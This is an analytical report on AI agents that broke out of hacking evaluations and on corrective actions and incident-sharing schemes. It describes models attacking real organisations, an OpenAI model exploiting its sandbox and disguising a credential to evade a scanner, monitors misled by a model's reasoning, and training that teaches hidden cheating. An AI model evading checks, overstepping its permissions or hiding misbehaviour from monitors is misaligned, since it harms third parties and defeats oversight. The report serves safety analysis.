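OpenAI's announcement of 21 July prompted Anthropic to check its own hacking evaluations. It began on 23 July, found signs of unexpected internet access and stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day. By the next day it had identified three incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs it reviewed. In each, one of Anthropic's Claude models had to find secret information on a fictional company's machines. The prompt stated that there was no internet access. However, a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which supplied the test environment, had left internet access available, and the models broke into the systems of three real organizations.

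None of Anthropic's controls ended these runs. Opus 4.7 downloaded and altered a company's user records until the company's server stopped responding. Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. PyPI's own security removed it within the hour, after 15 systems had run it. An internal research model stopped on its own after identifying its target as real.

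The first search missed a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic had relied on an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, and the agent overlooked a set of runs that also had internet access, including the one with this incident. Staff found these runs in August while collecting material for METR, which has agreed to investigate the incidents independently. In a letter dated 2 September, US congressman Greg Casar asked whether Anthropic could affirm that the original three incidents were the only ones (Casar, 2026). Anthropic published the fourth a week later.

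By then it had searched about 481 million transcripts, including many unrelated to hacking. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude then read the 9.2 million transcripts it flagged. The search found the four known incidents again and nothing else as severe. That is reassuring, but four cases are a small test, because a search that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6 per cent of the time.

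### Which controls Anthropic blames

In July Anthropic listed several controls that could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely: checking every route to the internet before the tests, monitoring the runs live, and reading transcripts and network logs more thoroughly. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, acknowledges that the company had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. The company's security drive in the spring had overlooked evaluations, especially those in other firms' environments.

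The prompt was a control that made matters worse. The statement "You have no internet access" described the environment incorrectly, which gave the models a reason to treat real systems as simulated. Anthropic now asks outside evaluators to write boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet," and to state which systems are in scope.

An experiment on the Opus 4.7 transcript suggests that telling the model it has no permission restrains it more than further evidence that the company is real. Anthropic reran the model from points in the original run and counted how often it acted against the real company. It did so in about 69 per cent of reruns with nothing changed, and in 67 per cent with an added registration record showing that the company had existed for years. A banner on the company's system stating that access was not permitted cut the figure to 23 per cent,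 mostly harmless reading. A note from the operator forbidding access cut it to zero. Opus 4.7 had already recognised the company as real, but it had not been clearly told that it had no permission. The result comes from one model, however, and clearer signs that the situation was real did little to restrain Mythos 5 until the evidence was unambiguous.

The control missing from the January incident was a working abort command, which would have ended the run before the model reached anyone else's systems. An early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own access to its target, recognised that the task had become impossible and tried to abort, but the command failed because of another configuration error. The model tried to give up seven more times, but between those attempts it broke into a third party's machine. The run ended only when the model reached its token limit.

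Anthropic has also withdrawn part of its initial interpretation. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had apparently believed they were in a simulation. In September it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said. It now finds that the models were reckless and interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing.

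In July, Anthropic was cautiously optimistic partly because the research model had decided to stop. When researchers reran the model from that point, it stopped only about 5 or 6 per cent of the time. A reviewer who recorded "the model recognised the target and stopped" as a working control would have been relying on behaviour that rarely recurred in the reruns.

### A monitor that believed the agent

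Anthropic then tested existing safeguards on the three July incidents. The filters that block customers' dangerous cyber requests would have stopped every run, but they reacted only to the instructions, before the model had done anything wrong. Like OpenAI's filters, they could hardly have been left on during a hacking test.

Auto mode, a safeguard in Anthropic's coding product that checks each action before it runs, would have denied 66 per cent of Mythos 5's actions and 55 per cent of Opus 4.7's, but only 7 per cent of the research model's. Anthropic suggests that the research model's run looked unusually like an ordinary exercise, which auto mode has instructions to allow.

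A monitor that reads transcripts after the run flagged about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions. It flagged about 50 per cent when the researchers removed the model's reasoning and left only instructions, tool calls and results. Mythos 5 had written repeatedly that nothing around it was real, and the monitor treated this as true. The reasoning hid the problem here, whereas in OpenAI's incident the agents' reasoning was useful to a monitor because it stated their plans openly. A company could run such a monitor with and without the reasoning and investigate any large difference, though this would produce more false alarms.

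Anthropic has since added a monitor that blocks attempts to leave a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. It reports that the monitor catches this behaviour reliably, but it built the monitor after the incidents. Outside evaluators must now confirm before every evaluation that the environment is sealed, let the model try to escape under supervision, check that the task is solvable, and watch runs live. Anthropic also says it was a mistake to leave out of Mythos 5's training some exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is blocked. It left them out partly because they seemed to make the model lazy.

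### Time to discover and time to tell

Anthropic told the affected organizations three days after it identified the July incidents, but the earliest had happened about three months before. In the Medicare case, detection and disclosure were both slow. An OpenAI agent under evaluation reached an Australian government statistics portal on 18 June 2026. Bouke reports that OpenAI detected this 54 days later, on 11 August, and that it became public after another 44 days, on 24 September. TechRadar reports that OpenAI took 84 days to notify Australia. If that count starts from the date of access, the notice came around 10 September, about 30 days after OpenAI detected the access.

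The delays in detection and notification need different fixes. If OpenAI had notified Australia as quickly as Anthropic notified its three organizations, the government would have heard about four weeks sooner. Detecting the incident within a day would have saved more than seven weeks.

Google's case also took months to become public. Its Gemini model entered real systems three times in May during an evaluation, and each time it stopped when it recognised the target was real. Bouke dates the disclosure to August, while press reports put it in September. Gemini's three stops are encouraging, but given what Anthropic found when it reran its research model, Gemini needs to be rerun too.

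Google's evaluation also used Irregular's environment, as did one in which a Meta model reached a real system. Bouke lists at least one case from each of the three labs in which the environment had an open route to the internet and a target that an agent could confuse with a real one. This looks like a common-cause failure, since the three labs' separate safety teams gave little protection against a weakness in their shared supplier.

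Open routes to the internet are the most common factor in Bouke's comparison, appearing in 19 of the 22 incidents. In 13, the agent carried on instead of stopping, and in at least six, it could not complete its task within its limits. These figures support Anthropic's new check that a task is solvable. They probably overstate how often boundaries fail, because developers have more reason to publish an event that reached somebody than one a firewall stopped.

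### The cases compared

| Case | What ended the event | Main missing control | Who found it, and after how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Nothing before the deletion; Railway recovered the data | Delayed deletion in the API | The founder, within 10 minutes |
| Replit, July 2025 | Nothing before the deletion | Permissions that kept the agent from live data | The user, within the month |
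| AWS, December 2025 | Not reported | Narrower permissions and peer review | Not reported |
| Anthropic, Opus 4.6, January 2026 | The run used up its allowance | A working abort command | Anthropic, about seven months |
| Anthropic, Opus 4.7, April 2026 | The target's server stopped responding | A sealed network and a stated scope | Anthropic, about three months |
| Anthropic, Mythos 5, 2026 | PyPI removed the package | A sealed network and live monitoring | Anthropic, up to about three months |
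| Anthropic, research model, June 2026 | The model stopped | A sealed network and live monitoring | Anthropic, one to two months |
| Medicare portal, June 2026 | Not reported | A sealed network and a protected credential | OpenAI, 54 days |
| Google, May 2026 | The model stopped | A sealed network | Not reported; public after three to four months |

The discovery times reflect the kind of harm more than the quality of monitoring. PocketOS noticed within minutes because its database was gone. Someone whose records an agent has read or copied may see nothing unusual, and neither of the organizations that Anthropic first reached had noticed the intrusion. For events without visible damage, AISI's three days in July and the nine days OpenAI took to connect its agents with Hugging Face are comparatively fast.

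The table contains only disclosed cases, which also makes discovery look faster than it is. Suppose companies find half of all such events after a month and the other half after a year. A reviewer in October 2026 who looks at the previous six months would see only the events found after a month, and could conclude that a month is normal. The January incident took about seven months to surface, and similar events from this summer may not surface until next year.

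The table also cannot show how often controls work. The operator's own control is not known to have stopped the agent in any row, but an event that a control stopped at once would rarely lead to a public report. Bouke notes that the published reports do not count blocked attempts, so they cannot show how often a barrier held. Cases from ordinary use are also scarce. Only one of Bouke's 22 incidents comes from deployment, and neither PocketOS nor AWS is among the 22, perhaps because Bouke requires a report from a developer, an evaluator or a public body. Anthropic's first three cases come from a search of a known number of runs, which gives a rate of about four runs in 100,000, but that rate counts only the transcripts the first search found.

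## From a finding to a changed control

Most of the companies in these cases promised changes afterwards. A change gives no protection until it is in place, and it may later stop working without anyone noticing. A complete corrective action therefore specifies the control that will change, one person responsible for it, a deadline, a test that the control works, and a later check that it still does.

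For the invented case of the test databases, the action could read: "By 30 June, the head of the database team will give the agent an account that cannot delete live data. A colleague will then use that account to try to delete a dummy table on the live server, and the server must refuse. This test will run automatically every week, and the head of the team will get a message if the deletion succeeds or the test doesn't run."

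If the action had no owner, the database team and the team that runs the agents could each assume the other was doing it. Without a test, the company might have a control that doesn't work. Anthropic's January run had an abort command, for example, but one trial in the same setup would probably have shown that it didn't work. The weekly attempt is the easiest part to leave out, because the review has closed by then. If an engineer restores the agent's old rights during an outage in September and forgets to remove them, the company's list will still show the action as done.

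Under the October practices, operators should also document their decision to restart and the remaining risk they have accepted, according to National Law Review. This record is useful for any gap the company decides to leave open. If an agent later gets through it, reviewers can see who accepted the risk and why.

### How Google tracks its actions

Google's engineers enter each action from a postmortem in their bug tracker, with an owner and a priority. In *The Site Reliability Workbook* (2018), Ben Treynor Sloss, who founded the company's reliability engineering team, says that any outage that affected users must lead to at least one action at one of the two highest priority levels, and that he reviews exceptions himself.

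*Postmortem Action Items* (2017), an article by Google engineers, shows how to reword actions that nobody could finish. A plan to investigate monitoring becomes a task to add an alert for when a service returns errors for more than 1 per cent of requests. A plan to make sure engineers check a database change before they apply it becomes an automatic check of every change.

Tracking of this kind shows whether somebody did the work, but a closed ticket is weak evidence that the control would stop the next event. Tracking can also distort the choice of action. If managers count closed tickets, the team has a reason to prefer actions it can close quickly, such as writing a new instruction, which usually takes a few minutes.

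### Reminding the agent or removing the permission

In the invented case, the company could add a line to the agent's prompt, "Never use a password that nobody gave you", or it could take away the agent's power to delete live data. Hospitals have a scale for comparing such choices, the action hierarchy, which the US Department of Veterans Affairs developed for its own medical centres. The National Patient Safety Foundation, an American charity, included it in *RCA2* (2015), its guidance on root cause analysis. (The name, read as "RCA squared", stands for root cause analysis and actions.)

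*Do patient safety incident investigations align with systems thinking?* uses an adapted version with three grades. Strong recommendations, such as engineering controls, depend least on people changing what they do. One example would change a hospital's electronic record so that only a registrar (a doctor training as a specialist) or someone more senior could authorise a change to the criteria for calling the emergency team. Medium recommendations change policies and working practices, for instance by standardising how staff pass on information. Weak recommendations, such as training, depend on people behaving differently.

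| Grade | In a hospital | For the agent in the invented case | What the action depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | A connector that fits only the right tube | An account that cannot delete live data | Somebody setting the permission correctly |
| Medium | A checklist before surgery | A second person's approval for each deletion | That person reading the request |
| Weak | A training session or a memo | A line in the prompt | The agent following it every time |

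*RCA2* tells review teams to include at least one strong or medium action, to make one person rather than a committee responsible for each action, and to define a measure that shows whether the action worked.

The grades reflect a judgment about which kinds of change usually last, so a weak action can still have a large effect. This may be especially true of agents. A training course wears off over months, but an agent can be given the same prompt at the start of every run. In Anthropic's reruns of the Opus 4.7 incident, a note from the operator forbidding access stopped the model every time. But OpenAI found that its models became worse at remembering instructions over long runs, so a reminder at the start is likely to be least reliable late in a run, when the agent has also had the most time to get into trouble.

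Removing an agent's permission can backfire. If staff sometimes need the agent to delete live data, someone in a hurry may lend it their own password, which could give it more access than it had before. The company can reduce that temptation by offering a separate account that works for one named deletion and expires after an hour.

NIST, NSA and CISA advise operators both to limit an agent's access to what its task requires and to give it instructions that clearly state the task's scope and any restrictions. The instructions are still needed for limits that permissions can't express. For instance, a company can stop a purchasing agent from placing orders, but it is much harder to use technical controls to stop the agent from promising a supplier that an order is coming.

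### What hospitals choose after their reviews

Medicine has unusually good, though discouraging, evidence about which actions review teams choose. *Our current approach to root cause analysis* (Kellogg et al., 2017) examined reviews from a large academic medical centre. According to ECRI (2017), which studies patient safety, there were 302 reviews from 2001 to 2008, and more than a third involved a patient's death. In 106 of them, the review teams proposed 731 solutions. The most common were training (20 per cent), changing a process (19.6 per cent) and reinforcing a policy (15.2 per cent), all of which the paper classes as weaker actions.

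Hibbert and colleagues (2018), in *Are root cause analyses recommendations effective and sustainable?*, used the Veterans Affairs scale to grade 1,137 recommendations from 227 reviews in the Australian state of Victoria. They rated 8 per cent as strong, 44 per cent as medium and 48 per cent as weak. A survey of the wider literature, *Exploring the “Black Box” of Recommendation Generation in Local Health Care*, found that less than 7 per cent of recommendations might be considered strong or focused on the system. *Improvement proposals and actions in medication error reports* found that most of the proposed improvements were weak or vague, or lacked any specific action.

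These percentages may be a little unfair to the hospitals, because a review with one strong recommendation and nine weak ones scores only 10 per cent, even if the strong one is enough to prevent a repeat. The label "process change" could also cover anything from removing a dangerous step to adding another form. But Hibbert and colleagues found that 72 per cent of the reviews contained no strong recommendation, so the low average isn't just the result of teams adding weak recommendations to a strong one.

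The literature survey suggests several reasons, including analysis methods that draw attention to individuals and a lack of training among investigators. *The problem with root cause analysis* (Peerally, Carr and colleagues, 2017) adds that organizational politics can influence a review, that hospitals often design or carry out the resulting controls badly, and that staff hear little about what came of it. The paper also criticizes studying each incident separately, which makes it hard to see that the same weakness keeps causing harm.

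Companies that use agents have some of the same incentives. A small firm can reword its prompt on the day of the event, but it may have to persuade a vendor to offer narrower permissions. Its review team will be tempted to change the prompt because that is the only part it controls, much as a hospital team may choose training because it has no budget for new equipment.

### Do reviews lead to fewer repeat events?

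At the hospital that Kellogg and colleagues studied, several types of event, including surgical staff leaving objects inside patients, happened again despite repeated reviews. Peerally and Dixon-Woods conclude in *Root cause analysis gone wrong* that it remains unclear whether root cause analysis makes patients safer, even though American hospitals have had for more than 15 years to use it after the most serious events.

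*How Much of Root Cause Analysis Translates into Improved Patient Safety* (Martin-Delgado et al., 2020) reviewed 21 studies and found two that could, to some extent, link root cause analysis to an improvement. That is thin support for such a widespread practice, but it doesn't show that reviews are useless, because the effect is hard to measure when the events are rare. Suppose a hospital leaves an object in a patient twice a year on average, changes its procedure, and then has two cases in two years instead of the expected four. Even if the change had done nothing, there would have been about a 24 per cent chance of seeing two or fewer cases.

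AI companies can measure the effect of a change more easily, by rerunning the agent from the recorded situation with and without the change. If the agent uses the stray password in 30 of 100 reruns before the change and in 3 of 100 afterwards, the drop is very unlikely to be luck. But the comparison covers only that situation. To learn whether the change also helps in daily work, the company has to keep counting near misses of the same type, which brings back the hospital's problem of small numbers.

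### When every event adds a control

The reviews in Kellogg and colleagues' study proposed 731 solutions, about seven for each review that proposed any. At that rate, a company that reviewed 30 near misses a year would make about 200 changes. Cook worries that remedies make systems more complicated, and many of these changes would be new alerts and approval steps, which take up staff time and can interfere with each other. A delay on deletions, for example, might keep the privacy team from erasing a customer's records by the legal deadline.

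Alerts are the clearest case, because people who see too many stop responding to them, a problem known as alert fatigue. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006) found that doctors overrode between 49 and 96 per cent of the drug safety warnings from their prescribing software. Many of those decisions were probably right, since a warning can be correct in general but irrelevant to the patient. But a doctor who gets used to dismissing irrelevant warnings is more likely to dismiss an important one.

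A new alert can therefore leave a company less protected. In the earlier example, a monitor produced about 1,000 false alarms a year, and staff reached a quarter of the alerts in time and had about a 20 per cent chance of catching a given breach. Suppose a review adds a rule that works perfectly in a replay test and raises the share of breaches flagged from 90 to 99 per cent, but also produces another 1,000 false alarms a year. The same staff would reach one alert in eight, and the chance of catching a breach would fall to 0.99 × 0.125 × 0.9, or about 11 per cent.

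Reviews should be able to merge and retire controls as well as add them. A company can keep records of its past near misses and run every monitoring rule on them whenever someone proposes a new rule. If two rules flag the same events from the same log, the company can probably remove one. If they use different logs, it may be worth keeping both, because one would still work if the other's log failed. A rule that hasn't raised an alert for a year needs a staged test before anyone removes it, since it could be broken or there could have been nothing to detect.

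Retiring a control is also risky for the person who approves it. They get little credit for the reduction in alerts, but are likely to be blamed if an agent later does what the removed rule was meant to catch. Giving each new alert an expiry date reduces this problem because the owner then has to justify keeping it with evidence. Permissions and network limits shouldn't expire automatically.

The objection is much weaker against strong actions. Removing the agent's ability to delete live data creates no alerts for anyone to read, and it may allow the company to drop an approval step. Companies that respond to every event with another warning therefore have the most reason to worry about piling up controls.

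### OpenAI's pause of a long-running model

OpenAI's July 2026 account describes a whole cycle of this kind, from failures in use to changed controls. It concerns a model that could work alone for very long periods and that OpenAI had used to disprove the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. When OpenAI gave some of its staff monitored access, the model misbehaved in ways that pre-deployment tests had missed.

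One failure happened while the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Its instructions were to post results only to Slack, OpenAI's internal chat service, but the contest rules called for a public submission on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, where earlier models had given up, and then submitted its result publicly. OpenAI closed the submission quickly but could not undo the disclosure, because other contestants had already seen it. Six later records cite it.

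In another case, the model was trying to get solutions that other systems had submitted privately. A scanner detected an access credential and blocked the model, so the model disguised the credential. It said in both its reasoning trace and its comments to the user that it was doing this to get around the scanner. OpenAI concluded, much as Huang does, that checks on single actions can miss an unacceptable overall result.

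OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, and trained the model to remember instructions over longer runs. It also added a monitor that follows the whole run and can pause it and alert the user, who may let the model continue if the alarm was false. It gave users better ways to inspect what the model had done. On the hospital scale, the automatic pause is probably the strongest of these changes, though it becomes an ordinary approval step once the user has to decide. OpenAI doesn't mention fixing the weakness in the sandbox, although it presumably did.

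OpenAI recreated a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved and ran it again with the new safeguards. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, and the company judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access and reports no serious circumvention in the several weeks that followed. It gives no figures for these results and doesn't say how many situations it used, how often the monitor interrupted legitimate work, or how often users overruled the monitor. Because the model was running live, it didn't always repeat the original behaviour, so the comparison is less exact than a replay of recorded runs. However, the test does show the safeguards acting on a model that could respond to them.

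Two of the missed actions also show how hard severity is to judge. In one, the model issued a command to end every process it was allowed to end on its machine, but the command timed out. In the other, it tried without good reason to log in to other employees' machines, and failed. A "low" rating seems fair for the first, since the damage would have stayed on one machine. The second is more worrying because the model was trying to reach other people's work, and the permissions on those machines probably kept it out.

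OpenAI published the account on 20 July, the same day its staff connected the company's agents with the attack on Hugging Face. The evaluations behind that attack lacked the trace monitoring that already covered most internal use of coding agents, even though the contest submission had happened during an internal evaluation. A corrective action therefore also needs a stated scope, with a list of the other places where the same failure could occur and a decision about each one.

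OpenAI made the first version of the safeguards deliberately cautious and has since adjusted them to interrupt users less. This is a sensible response to alert fatigue, but every adjustment changes the control, so the company would have to repeat the original tests each time to know that the safeguards still catch what they caught before access resumed.

### Training a model on its own incidents

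A developer can also use an incident to train the model. But if training penalises whatever a monitor flags, the model can learn to avoid being flagged while continuing the behaviour.

Penalising a model when a monitor catches it cheating can train it to hide the cheating. Suppose a model earns 1 point for passing a coding task and loses 2 points whenever the monitor flags it. Honest work passes 40 per cent of the time, so it earns 0.4 points on average. Cheating always passes. Open cheating is flagged 95 per cent of the time, so it earns 1 − 1.9, or −0.9 points. Hidden cheating is flagged 10 per cent of the time, so it earns 1 − 0.2, or 0.8 points. Training favours whatever earns the most, which here is hidden cheating. If the developer instead repairs the task so that cheating no longer passes, hidden cheating earns −0.2 points and honest work earns the most.

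OpenAI demonstrated the effect in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, March 2025). The researchers trained a model on coding tasks that it could pass by cheating, for instance by making the program skip its tests. A monitor model that read the reasoning trace caught about 95 per cent of the main kinds of cheating, while one that saw only the actions caught about 60 per cent. The researchers then penalised traces that revealed an intention to cheat. The model behaved somewhat better at first, but with more training it went on cheating and stopped writing about it, and the monitor missed most of the cases. They recommended that developers avoid putting strong training pressure directly on reasoning traces, even if this means accepting a model that sometimes plans to misbehave.

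Drori, Marks and colleagues (2025) found in *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* that penalising only a model's final output, and leaving the trace alone, can also make traces less informative. A model that learns to produce harmless-looking answers may begin to write harmless-looking reasoning as well. A trace that looks innocent also makes an innocent-looking answer more likely, so training reinforces both together. Drori, Marks and colleagues also tested ways to reduce the effect, with some success.

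This makes a fall in alerts ambiguous. Suppose a model breaks its limits in 25 of 1,000 runs and the monitor flags 20 of them. After retraining, it flags two. The model may now break its limits in only two or three runs, or it may still do so in 25 while the monitor catches 8 per cent of them. To tell which, the company needs evidence that played no part in the training, such as server logs, decoy passwords, or a second monitor whose results it never uses to reward or penalise the model. OpenAI reports that improving its long-running model on tests built from incidents led to safer behaviour in real use. Safer behaviour in real use is better evidence than a higher test score, but it still depends on the company noticing misbehaviour when it happens.

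National Law Review reports that the October practices address this with "training-safe recovery". Its first condition, that recovery must not reinforce the behaviour, can fail even if nobody penalises anything. OpenAI found that training had rewarded some of its agents' improper probing before the Hugging Face attack. If a developer in such a case repaired the network but resumed from the latest copy of the model, the model would keep whatever it had already learned.

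To recover more safely, the developer would probably begin by going back to a copy of the model saved before the behaviour was rewarded and repairing the tasks that rewarded it. The developer would also keep the affected runs out of later training but preserve them as evidence. This could throw away weeks of expensive work, and somebody first has to find out when the behaviour began, which may be well before the first alert.

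The other condition, that later misbehaviour must not become harder to detect, is more difficult to meet because the developer's choices can have the same effect as a penalty. If a team retrains a model in ten ways and releases the version with the fewest alerts, it may pick the one that is best at avoiding the monitor, even though no alert directly affected the training. The team can reduce this risk by choosing the model with one monitor and checking it with another that it hasn't used before. But the second monitor becomes a little less independent each time it influences a decision, so the team will eventually need a new one.

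## Sharing near misses between organisations

A corrective action protects only the organisation that takes it, unless others learn what went wrong. The best-known example is the crash of TWA Flight 514 on 1 December 1974. The crew were flying towards Dulles airport, near Washington, through cloud and turbulence when a controller cleared them for the approach. They took this to mean that they could descend immediately to 1,800 feet, but that altitude was safe only further along the route. The aircraft hit a mountaintop in Virginia, and all 92 people on board died.

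Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood a clearance in the same way and narrowly missed the same mountain. After landing, they found out how close they had come and told their airline, which had recently started an internal reporting programme. United warned its own pilots but had no established way to warn TWA's. A warning was also a weak action, because pilots and controllers each thought the other was responsible for keeping the aircraft clear of the ground, and one airline couldn't settle who was.

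The Railway customer's support thread was a similar warning 11 days before the PocketOS deletion. Any other customer could have read it, but nobody had the job of recognising the hazard and warning others.

### How the Aviation Safety Reporting System works

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, opened a national reporting programme in 1975. It soon passed the work to NASA because pilots were unlikely to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026), which compares incident reporting in nine US industries, calls NASA's programme, the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), the gold standard for voluntary reporting.

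Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can send reports to NASA. At least two analysts with long experience in aviation read each report, and they may call the reporter for details. NASA then removes names and anything else that could identify the people involved. It returns the part of the form that carries the reporter's name, so it can't tell afterwards who wrote the report. If the report describes a hazard that others could meet, NASA alerts whoever can remove it, such as an airport with a confusing taxiway sign, but it can't order a repair. It also publishes edited reports in a database and a monthly newsletter.

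Reporters get limited immunity in return. The FAA doesn't use the reports to punish anyone, except where they concern accidents or crimes. When it learns of a violation in another way, such as from radar, it records the violation but waives the penalty if the pilot broke the rule inadvertently, has had no other violation in the past five years, and sent a report within 10 days. A pilot who has strayed from an assigned altitude therefore has a good reason to report it to NASA promptly, whether or not anyone else noticed.

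By 2023 the system had received more than two million reports, according to Wei and Heim, or roughly 42,000 a year on average. They credit it with finding hazards that no other source had revealed. The number of accidents it has prevented is hard to estimate, because aircraft, training and air traffic control all improved over the same decades.

The number of reports is a poor measure of danger because it depends on how willing people are to report. Suppose one airline has 200 near misses a year and its crews report a tenth of them, while another has 40 and its crews report four-fifths. The first airline will have 20 reports and the second 32, although the first had five times as many near misses. NASA also can't verify most of the reports it receives. They are good evidence that a hazard exists, but they don't reliably show how common it is or whether it is getting worse.

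A shared collection of near-miss reports can help a reviewer judge whether a gap in controls was foreseeable. But with two million reports on file, a reviewer can find an earlier warning for almost any accident, so having analysts read the reports and send out alerts matters more than the size of the database.

### The accident investigator

ASRS relies on voluntary reports, whereas the NTSB, which investigates transport accidents, chooses its cases and can legally demand evidence. Like NASA, which runs ASRS, the NTSB has no regulatory authority. It lets manufacturers, airlines and outside experts take part in investigations. Wei and Heim write that their participation made the process more collaborative, partly because companies that join gain access to information about the accident. US law also keeps the NTSB's conclusions out of lawsuits for damages, although lawyers can use much of the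 factual material.

A crew can use the reporting system to describe a misunderstanding that left no trace on any recording, but nobody has checked the account. The NTSB can test an account against flight recorders and wreckage, but only for a limited number of events, and usually after somebody has been hurt.

### Why the railways could not copy it

The rail regulator modelled its Confidential Close Call Reporting System closely on the aviation system and also asked NASA to run it. Only 23 of about 800 US railway companies took part, and Wei and Heim report that some left because they thought it ineffective. A trusted operator and a promise of confidentiality were therefore not enough to secure wide participation. The FAA had involved the aviation industry from the start, and it works with labour unions, which are rare in AI companies, in one of its other reporting programmes.

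Wei and Heim doubt that the aviation model would suit AI. Developers compete hard and have been reluctant to share data about their models. Agents also cause harm in many industries, so the people who know about a near miss may work for a developer, a hosting company, a car rental firm or a hospital. Farm pesticides may be a closer parallel, since poison control centres, doctors, laboratories, state governments and several federal agencies all collect reports about them.

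The aviation system also depends on individuals who gain from reporting, as a pilot does when a report protects her licence. An AI engineer has no licence to lose and is more likely to fear being dismissed or breaching a confidentiality agreement. A regulator cannot remove those risks by promising to waive penalties. If the company files the report instead, managers and lawyers will probably review it first and consider how it might affect sales and lawsuits. They may also not know what the engineer knows. Leaders at OpenAI, for example, were unaware of the significance of the agents' message board weeks after a team there had seen it.

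Removing names makes a report anonymous when it could be about any of thousands of crews and airports. Only a handful of developers train the most capable agents, so many readers would be able to identify the developer from a report about agents that turned a package store into a message board. Far more companies use agents without training them, and a report from one of those companies could be properly anonymous. A scheme for their engineers might resemble ASRS more than a scheme for the labs would.

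### Trade secrets and lawsuits

Trade secrets are less of an obstacle to sharing a near miss when the report is about controls. A useful report on the invented case could read: "An agent's password had expired. It found another in a project file and used it to log in to the live database. The account could delete data, and no alert covered the login. A colleague happened to notice and stopped the run." Other companies could immediately check for the same gaps, and the report reveals nothing about how the developer trained the model. To explain why the agent looked for another password, the developer might have to disclose training data and methods, which it would have much stronger reasons to protect.

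Security is a more serious objection. Publishing an unrepaired gap in a widely used sandbox might make it more dangerous. Wei and Heim distinguish safety hazards, which people need to share to learn from them, from security weaknesses, which are risky to share. Many near misses with agents involve both. The usual solution in software is to tell the vendor privately and publish after the repair, as OpenAI did when it told JFrog about the flaw in Artifactory. Other companies that rely on the same product stay exposed in the meantime, unless the vendor can warn them without giving the details.

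Fear of lawsuits also discourages sharing. In one survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72 per cent of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the law kept the reports out of court. Firms that expect a lawsuit may also write less down, which would leave their own reviewers with less evidence. National Law Review advises companies to run investigations under a lawyer's direction where appropriate, to preserve legal privilege (the rule that keeps communications with lawyers confidential). This advice is sensible for the company, but it makes it harder for others to learn from the incident, because a company that shares a privileged report with competitors may lose the protection.

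Even companies willing to share their near-miss reports would struggle to combine them. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, find no agreement on where a near miss ends and an incident begins, or whether a recurring failure counts once or many times. They also note that mature high-risk industries monitor near misses systematically, but AI has no widely adopted system for doing so. The schemes they survey mostly classify incidents by the cause of the failure or the harm that followed. A reader could search a database built on these schemes for every case of financial loss, but not for every case in which an alarm was off.

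Sidhu and colleagues also cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automatic monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of incidents. That study covered production incidents of all kinds, so the share could be quite different for agents that exceed their limits. It still suggests that a scheme relying only on automatic alerts would miss many incidents.

### The October 2026 practices, stage by stage

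The practices from NIST, NSA and CISA are the most detailed official guidance so far on what operators should do about such events and whom they should tell. The ten practices are voluntary and divided into five stages. They are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, though companies that deploy such agents may use them too.

In the first stage, Prepare, operators limit what agents can reach. They use infrastructure only once where possible and restrict communication between agents to intended channels, which would have made it much harder for OpenAI's agents to leave each other notes. They route any necessary network access through a monitored gateway, ideally one that permits only listed addresses. They also look for places where an agent could leave something that outlasts its run, and for ways it could copy a model's weights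 or run a model unobserved. Finally, they write a policy that sets a response to each defined scenario, build ways to enforce it automatically, and hold drills.

NIST, NSA and CISA want operators to prepare partly by opening a channel for reports from affected third parties and by working with independent auditors. A channel at each developer helps only people who know which developer to contact. For about a week after the intrusion ended in July, nobody had connected OpenAI's agents with the attack on Hugging Face, so a single central address would have helped more than a separate inbox at every lab.

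The second stage, Detect, begins with a written boundary for each agent. Without one, staff can't recognise a near miss. Operators then monitor four layers, which National Law Review lists as the model, the harness (the scaffolding around it), the host machine and the network. The security executive writing in TechRadar objects that the list omits identity, meaning the accounts and tokens through which an agent acts on other companies' systems. The criticism is fair because the PocketOS agent did its damage with a token, and all Railway could see of the agent was the request carrying that token.

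*Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the agencies also warn against relying only on AI systems to monitor other AI systems. Earlier that month, METR's president, Chris Painter, had told Congress that frontier companies do almost exactly this in their test environments because there is too much data for people to read. A company following the advice would probably have to let models do most of the reading and have people review only the alerts and random samples.

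Reporting a vulnerability to its vendor helps the vendor's other customers, but everything else in the Respond and Recover stages stays inside the company. In the Respond stage, operators automatically shut down the affected runs, pause similar agents, revoke any passwords or tokens the agents obtained, rebuild compromised environments and preserve the evidence. In the Recover stage, they rebuild from verified copies of the model and software, patch or report the vulnerabilities the agent used, and write an after-action report. If the incident happened in training, they also choose a recovery method that doesn't reinforce the behaviour or hide it.

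Most sharing happens in the last stage, Report. Operators notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised, including systems it only passed through on the way to its target. They give responders at those organisations timelines and transcripts, and share lessons with the developers, evaluators and infrastructure providers they work with. After meeting their legal duties, they voluntarily send information on incidents and near misses to the AI centres at NIST and the NSA. According to The Vanguard USA, the agencies also want operators to tell the public, where appropriate, as early as feasible.

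Under these practices, a voluntary report should focus on the unsanctioned actions and the explanation for them, not only on which systems were compromised. This works well when an agent tried a forbidden password, but poorly when the near miss is an alarm that somebody left off, because there is no unsanctioned action to describe. The report could reasonably also state which control failed, how it failed and how long the failure went unnoticed.

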